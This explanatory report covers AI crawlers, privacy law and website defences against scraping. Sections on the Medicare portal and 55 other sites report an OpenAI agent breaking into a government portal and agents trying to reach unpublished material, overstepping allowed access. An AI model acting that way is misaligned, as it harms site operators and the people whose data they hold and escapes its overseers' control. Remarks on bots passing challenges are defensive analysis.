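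Twelve data protection authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, said in a joint statement on scraping in August 2023 that privacy law in most countries still applies to publicly accessible personal information. In the European Union, for example, a company needs a legal basis to collect and use such information, and normally has to tell the people concerned. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Google Spain* (2014) that a man could ask Google to remove search links to old newspaper notices about his debts, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep the notices online.

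Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs of faces from public web pages and sells a tool that identifies a person from a picture. In 2021, Canadian privacy commissioners rejected its argument that it needed no consent because the pictures were public. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and has disputed the authority's power over it, so the fine may be hard to collect.

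US law gives people less control over such information. California's main privacy statute, for instance, largely excludes information that a person has lawfully made public. A donor database such as PatronView would therefore face much stricter rules for covering people in Paris than it does for covering Americans.

Privacy law also puts duties on the sites that bots scrape. The authorities' 2023 statement says that social media companies and other operators must protect the personal information they host from unlawful scraping, and that a mass scraping incident may count as a data breach they must report. In 2022 Ireland's authority fined Meta €265 million after data that others had scraped on up to 533 million Facebook users appeared online. An operator that hosts personal profiles may therefore be legally required to limit bots, even if they cause no problems for its servers.

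The authorities have not banned AI companies from collecting personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that a company developing a model may be able to justify this by its "legitimate interest" if it can show that the collection is necessary and doesn't override people's rights. The board listed several safeguards that could help, including leaving out sites that object through robots.txt. Robots.txt, which Stein compared to a sign on a lawn, may therefore matter more in a European privacy case.

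### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and messages tabled in parliament in November.

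OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or login details, or that it had deleted anything. The agency's server records would be a useful check, since OpenAI was reporting on its own agent.

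OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. The size of the review helps explain why OpenAI took so long to find the incident, but not why it then waited about four weeks to report it.

The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. By 15 September they had confirmed the weakness it described. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

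The complaint had almost nothing to do with server load. Operators usually notice an overloaded site at once, because pages slow down and readers complain, but Services Australia learned about this intrusion nearly three months later, from the company responsible. The agency needed to close the weakness and find out exactly what the agent had read. A faster server or larger cache would not have helped, and limiting the request rate is little use when a handful of requests can do the harm.

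### US agencies and 55 other sites

OpenAI also disclosed that its models had interacted with US government websites, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). OpenAI reported that the models had accessed only public data there. This should reassure people whose records those agencies hold, but it doesn't settle whether the models had permission for everything they did, because a bot can bypass a site's controls even when it collects only publicly available statistics.

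The digital forensics company Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI agents had taken data from 55 websites between March and 20 September 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). They included sites run by the FBI, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group. Most of the data was public, but Asymmetric also described attempts to reach material that operators had not meant to publish.

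OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity consisted of "routine research tasks" using public information. That may be true of most of the 55 sites. Asymmetric had begun its work only days before it published, and no outside party had confirmed its findings when Smalley wrote on 1 October. It relied entirely on public traces of the agents' activity and said it could not tell from them whether the agents had reached sensitive data.

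The count of 55 therefore includes some visits that may have been harmless and some that may not have been. Reading the FBI's public crime statistics belongs at the first step of the scale, and the Medicare intrusion belongs at the last. Even if the agents had sent 10,000 requests to each site, that would average about 50 a day, which would hardly affect a national agency's servers. Wikimedia's findings about OpenAI's agents, by contrast, also include a complaint about load.

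### Who is responsible for an agent's decisions

The CFAA covers intentional access, and a comparable offence in Australia's criminal code requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI asked its agent to research medical spending, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that anyone at the company told it to break into the portal. A prosecutor would have to show that a person or company had the required intent, and instructions to do ordinary research are weak evidence of that.

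The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity would not help OpenAI much if another court followed it. Comet's assistant acted for a customer, who was the person accessing Amazon. The Medicare agent had no outside customer and acted for OpenAI. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI was probably the one using it. But a court could accept this and still find that OpenAI did not intend the intrusion.

A negligence claim may fit better, since it would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it gave web access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards. No court has ruled on such a claim over these incidents. The evidence would include what OpenAI knew about earlier misbehaviour, how closely it watched the agent and how quickly somebody could have stopped it. Most of the relevant records belong to OpenAI, so a website operator would probably need a court order or a government inquiry to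 see them.

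## What blocking, charging and bulk downloads achieve

Every remedy for excessive crawling burdens someone. Operators pay for larger caches, readers wait while sites check their browsers, and AI companies would pay if sites charged for each page. Most remedies also do nothing about at least one of the three harms.

### Caching and lighter pages

EFF advises operators to start with a cache, and notes that some services offer one free to non-commercial sites. It then suggests replacing pages built from a database on every visit with static pages, which are ready-made files. The directory of 50,000 wedding and meeting halls could build all its pages this way every night. If each page takes a fifth of a second, this would take about 2.8 hours of processor time, or 14 cents at 5 cents an hour. A crawler could then read the whole site ten times a day without making the server build any more pages,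 though the operator would still pay for bandwidth.

Operators should usually start by serving pages prepared in advance. These pages load faster, and readers lose very little (a hall's new rent might appear a day late). But operators can't prepare every page this way, because a library catalogue, for example, allows too many possible searches. EFF hopes that makers of web software will help by having sites save a static copy of a page when somebody first requests it, and by giving crawlers separate addresses to read from.

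AI companies could also stop fetching pages they already have. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy of Cloudflare writes that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. Cloudflare is testing a service that would tell AI search companies which pages have changed, so their crawlers can skip the rest. At best this would halve those crawlers' requests. It would probably save origin servers less than half of the work these crawlers cause, since caches already answer many repeat requests.

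### Rate limits and country blocks

A rate limit blocks visitors who send too many requests in a given time. Operators usually count requests by network address, which is effective against a crawler that uses only a few addresses. On the worst day at the University of North Carolina's library, however, each address sent an average of 28 requests. A limit low enough to stop that traffic would also block a student who opened 30 catalogue records. Whole offices and campuses can share one address, so a strict limit may block a group of readers before it stops a scraper.

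It is safer to limit the function that takes a lot of computing power. The library did this by rejecting off-campus searches with more than about ten filters, which affected almost nobody.

Nick Gray blocked all of China from his site, PatronView, on 23 April 2026, the day after it received 3.6 million requests, and saw relief immediately. A similar flood came from Vietnam a few days later, so he blocked Vietnam, and then Singapore. This was practical for him because 97% of his search visitors come from the United States and Canada. It would not suit a university with students abroad or a project with programmers all over the world. Residential proxy services also let their customers choose the country an address comes from, so a determined scraper can return through American home internet connections.

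### Browser challenges and proof-of-work

A challenge tests a visitor's browser before the site sends a page. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains that Cloudflare, for instance, looks for known signs of automation, runs JavaScript checks and uses machine learning to score how likely a request is to be automated. During the April flood, Cloudflare issued 1.18 million challenges on PatronView in about ten hours. Gray says an alarming number of the bots passed.

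Some sites use a proof-of-work check instead, which makes the visitor's computer solve a puzzle. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects adopted in 2025, works this way. The server sends the browser a random string of characters. The browser adds a number to the string and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of digits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. It tries one number after another until the output begins with enough zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so finding four zeros takes an average of

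16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 attempts

The browser then sends back the number that worked, and the server can check it with one calculation. In tests of *NGCaptcha* (2025), which combines such a puzzle with a picture test, browsers typically solved the puzzle in one to two seconds.

A reader solves the puzzle once and receives a cookie that admits them to the rest of the site. A crawler that poses as thousands of separate visitors can't easily share one cookie among them, so it may have to solve a new puzzle for every page. At 1.5 seconds per puzzle, solving one for each of the 648,861 requests the library received on its worst day would have taken 270 hours of processor time.

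At 5 cents an hour, that computing time costs about $13.50. To raise the bill to $1,000, the library would need a puzzle 74 times as hard, and each reader would wait almost two minutes. Someone with an old phone would wait even longer, while a scraping company can use fast machines and efficient code.

Proof-of-work began as a defence against junk email, and *CAPoW* (2023) cites an early argument that it would not work for that purpose. *ScrambleSuit* (2013), which describes a tool for evading internet censorship, rejected proof-of-work puzzles because any puzzle hard enough to stop a well-equipped censor would also be impractical for ordinary users.

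Proof-of-work can still stop many crawlers, mainly because simple scrapers don't run JavaScript, so they never attempt the puzzle. In the *NGCaptcha* tests, the server refused every script that skipped it. A scraper's owner can get past the puzzle by switching to a real browser, which makes each page slower and more expensive to fetch, but not prohibitively so.

Challenges can also turn away the people a site exists to serve. EFF warns operators to consider the harm to privacy and usability before using CAPTCHAs or proof-of-work. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, has warned since 2005 that picture puzzles shut out blind people, and the usual audio alternative doesn't help people who are also deaf. Proof-of-work checks don't require sight or hearing, so they are fairer to disabled readers than picture puzzles. But they exclude people who turn off JavaScript for security,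 and they can be slow on the cheap devices that poorer readers are more likely to own.

### Cloudflare's defaults

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission. More than a million of its customers had already turned on blocking. The default matters because many site owners never write any rules, as the survey of artists showed. Requests that Cloudflare refuses never reach the origin server, so blocking reduces the server's load as well as keeping pages from the crawlers that Cloudflare recognises.

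Some crawlers gather pages for both search and training. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced in July 2026 that from 15 September Cloudflare would judge these crawlers by the strictest rule that applied to them. Any customer who blocked training would therefore have blocked Googlebot too, and Google supplies about nine in ten of the referrals that Cloudflare counts.

Cloudflare changed that plan before the date arrived. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added a setting called "Disallow AI Training". This blocks the crawlers that Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI use only for training. It lets in the mixed crawlers from Google, Apple and Microsoft, and adds a robots.txt rule as a request to those companies not to train on the pages. Microsoft plans to support the rule from early 2027. About 17% of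 Cloudflare's sites refuse training, while fewer than 1% refuse search.

The compromise keeps sites in search results, but it doesn't reduce the load from mixed crawlers, which fetch the same pages as before. The operator also has to trust these companies not to train on what they fetch, though Cloudflare asks for some evidence. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* reports that a company must tell site owners which pages it made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

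Owners can now seriously harm their own sites by choosing the wrong setting. In August 2026, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed an anecdotal claim that blocking training bots had kept sites out of Google. This is weak evidence, but since September the stricter "Block" setting has deliberately shut out all three mixed crawlers. *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* (Manic, 2026) also objects that Cloudflare writes a site's robots.txt from three choices, which are too coarse to set a separate policy for each crawler. For example, a newspaper that licensed its articles to one AI company could not use these choices to admit that company's training crawler and block the others.

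### Publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that blocking AI crawlers reduced readership at large newspapers and other news sites, although publishers might hope it would bring readers back. They studied 30 sites, including CNN and The New York Times, of which 24 disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt at some point, mostly in the second half of 2023. Because the sites acted in different weeks, the researchers could compare each one with others that had not yet blocked the crawlers or never did.

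Within six weeks of blocking, weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to the comparison sites. Some of the missing visits could have been bots, so the researchers also used a panel that records the browsing of American households. It showed a similar drop of about 6%, but the panel was small and the uncertainty ranged from a 14% loss to a 2% gain.

The researchers tested several other explanations. Traffic at the sites that blocked had not been falling faster beforehand, and 19 of the 24 made no other change to robots.txt around the same time. When the researchers assigned random blocking dates to the sites, the apparent losses mostly disappeared.

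It is still unclear why blocking would have reduced visits so much and so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI assistants mentioned the newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. But the pages a training crawler collects reach the public only when a company releases a model trained on them, which usually takes months. Blocking fetchers could have had an effect sooner, but AI assistants sent publishers very few visitors at the time. Only six of the 30 sites never blocked AI crawlers, so something else that affected those six could also have distorted the comparison.

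The loss became statistically indistinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. Among the 500 largest news sites, it was clear only in the top 50, and the estimate for sites ranked 101 to 500 was slightly positive. The main analysis ends before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. The study is therefore good evidence that large publishers gained no readers by blocking, but weaker evidence that they suffered a lasting loss. A publisher might accept a temporary loss to get a better price for a licence.

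### Archives and researchers caught by the blocks

Publishers' rules against AI companies often cover other organizations' bots too. Zhao and Berman noticed that three News Corp sites (MarketWatch, the New York Post and The U.S. Sun) disallowed archiving crawlers in robots.txt at about the same time as AI bots. The archiving crawlers included ia_archiver, a name long associated with the Internet Archive.

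*terms.txt* cites a much larger audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains used in public collections of training text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the text in those collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites. They warn that these rules also keep out archives and academic researchers, because robots.txt has no way to set rules by a crawler's purpose. An operator can exempt an archive by name, but only if they know it exists.

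### Bulk downloads and paid feeds

Some operators would give their material away if companies stopped fetching it page by page. Wikimedia has published free copies of Wikipedia's text for many years. A company can download one large file instead of making millions of requests, and Wikimedia can serve that file from a machine that readers don't use.

Since 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation has sold a feed called Wikimedia Enterprise, which sends companies Wikipedia's articles and updates in a consistent format. Anyone may reuse the text under a free licence, so customers pay for speed and convenience. Google became the first paying customer in 2022.

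Crawlers keep coming to Wikipedia despite the free download, partly because a program built to read the whole web already reads Wikipedia, as Wikimedia's Birgit Mueller pointed out. To use the download, crawler operators have to write another program to unpack it, for one site among millions. The download is also out of date within days, so an assistant can't rely on it to answer a question about this morning's news. Wikimedia has no equivalent download for most of its images.

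Companies that crawl websites have little reason to switch to bulk downloads, because they don't pay for the load their crawlers create. If an engineer needs three days to set up a feed, at an assumed $800 a day, the company spends $2,400 to save Wikimedia money. The switch benefits the company only if fetching pages becomes slower or more expensive than using the feed. Bulk downloads are therefore likely to work best alongside rate limits that apply only to ordinary pages.

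Free bulk downloads would not suit a commercial directory. A free file of all 50,000 halls would reduce the load on its server but give a rival the entire product. The directory could instead sell the file under a contract, as large publishers already do with their articles. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI platforms in about a year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. But a small site rarely has enough material to make a negotiation worthwhile for an AI company.

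### Payment per crawl and payment per answer

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl is meant to allow such payments without negotiation. An operator can allow, block or charge each AI crawler, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize AI content access*. If a crawler requests a priced page, the server replies with status 402, "payment required". The crawler can then agree to pay or leave. Cloudflare adds up the charges and bills the crawler's owner daily. The system began as a private test on 1 July 2025 and works only for sites that route their traffic through Cloudflare.

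Charging for each fetch addresses the complaint about load fairly well, since the operator's costs also rise with each fetch. Amazon's crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day at PatronView before Gray blocked it. At a fifth of a cent per page, Amazon would have owed him $234 a day, more than twice his usual monthly infrastructure bill. Amazon would probably have crawled far less, which would also have solved the problem.

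A fee per fetch poorly reflects the revenue a publisher loses when AI answers replace visits to its site, because a company can fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers. Suppose a company pays a fifth of a cent for a page and uses it in 5,000 answers, and 50 of the people who read those answers would otherwise have visited the site. At $20 in advertising revenue per thousand page views, the publisher loses $1, which is 500 times the fee. If the company instead fetches the page every day and never uses it, it pays the fee every day even though its answers take no visits from the publisher.

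For this reason Cloudflare began changing the system to Pay Per Use in July 2026. Conroy describes experiments with two AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Ceramic will pay publishers when their pages appear in its search results and tell them which searches led there, while You.com's agents will be able to buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them. This ties payment much more closely to the value of the page, but the publisher has to rely on the AI company's records because the site's own logs don't show when an answer uses its pages. Pay Per Use also does nothing about crawlers that fetch far more pages than they use.

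### Prices in a text file

*terms.txt*, which Rajarshi Chowdhury proposed in September 2026, would let any operator charge bots without going through Cloudflare. The operator publishes a file that sets terms for each part of the site and each purpose. In Chowdhury's example, search crawlers and archives read articles for free, while training crawlers pay a fifth of a cent per request. Agents pay one cent to read a premium page, and training crawlers can't read premium pages.

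The bot signs its request to prove which company runs it, and includes its purpose in the signed part. The server checks the signature and looks up the terms. It then sends the page with a signed receipt, asks for payment with status 402, or refuses. The server logs every receipt, so the two sides can later compare their accounts of what the company fetched. In Chowdhury's tests, the checks added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to a request, which is negligible for a page that takes 200 milliseconds to build. He ran the tests on a single machine, and no busy site has tried the system yet.

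Under the proposal, an archive doesn't have to pay the price meant for an AI company, which answers one serious objection to charging. But a company could say it was crawling for search and then train on the pages. The server couldn't detect the lie when the request arrived, though the signature would prove which company had lied, and that might help in a lawsuit.

A company can also avoid the fee by leaving its requests unsigned, since the example file lets unsigned visitors, including people with ordinary browsers, read articles free. Chowdhury acknowledges his system can't stop such scraping. He hopes companies will sign because only signed bots can buy premium pages or use a subscriber's access. That is a reasonable incentive for a company whose AI assistant serves newspaper subscribers, but a company using a disguised scraper to copy a library's public catalogue gains nothing by signing.

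### Making AI companies pay for damage

A law could instead make AI companies pay for damage after it happens. Senators from both parties suggested this for AI agents at a hearing in autumn 2026, as Greig reported on 5 October. Wikimedia complained the same day that the burden of securing systems against agents was falling on everyone except the companies that run the agents.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that day that people "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Large benefits wouldn't settle who should pay for the damage. A delivery company is useful too, and it still pays when one of its vans hits a wall. If agents are worth more than the harm they cause, their owners can compensate the victims and still gain overall.

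Opponents of AI liability made a better argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have let the state sue developers of the largest models over some catastrophic harms. They said that developers can't foresee everything other people will do with a model, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage open releases. This is a good reason to be careful about holding a developer responsible for a stranger's scraper. The argument is much less persuasive for the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, because OpenAI built that agent, ran it and chose its task.

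Even if a law made companies pay for damage regardless of how careful they had been, a website operator would still have to prove that a company's agents caused it. Wikimedia has not yet managed to do this for the May outage. Liability would also do little against a scraper that nobody can identify.

### Matching remedies to harms

Few of these remedies protect private data, since a single request can expose it. An operator has to put confidential files behind a login, have the server check which files each account may open, and fix weaknesses like the one in the Medicare portal.

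| Remedy | Load | Competing reuse | Access to private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching and static pages | Strong for pages the operator can prepare in advance | None | None |
| Rate limits and country blocks | Good against crawlers that use few addresses or countries | Weak, since a rival can copy slowly | Very weak |
| Challenges and proof-of-work | Good against simple bots | Makes copying slightly more expensive | No substitute for a password |
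| Blocking named AI crawlers | Good if they use their real names | Partial, since a company can get copies elsewhere | Very weak |
| Free bulk downloads | Good if companies use them | Makes copying easier | None |
| Payment per crawl | Good for crawlers that agree to pay | Weak, since one fetch can serve many answers | None |
| Payment per use | Little direct effect | Good if the AI company reports its use honestly | None |
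| *terms.txt* | Good for bots that sign their requests | Partial, since a company can misstate its purpose | Can limit subscriber pages to authorised agents |
| Logins and permissions | Strong | Partial, since a rival can open an account | Strong if the software has no flaws |
| Liability for damage | Compensation if the operator can identify the sender | Depends on what the law counts as damage | Compensation after the event |

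Logins help with all three harms, but they burden readers the most. An operator can avoid most of that burden by requiring a login only for private data or for requests that take a lot of server work. The library, for example, could leave its ordinary catalogue records open to everyone and require an account only for searches with many filters.
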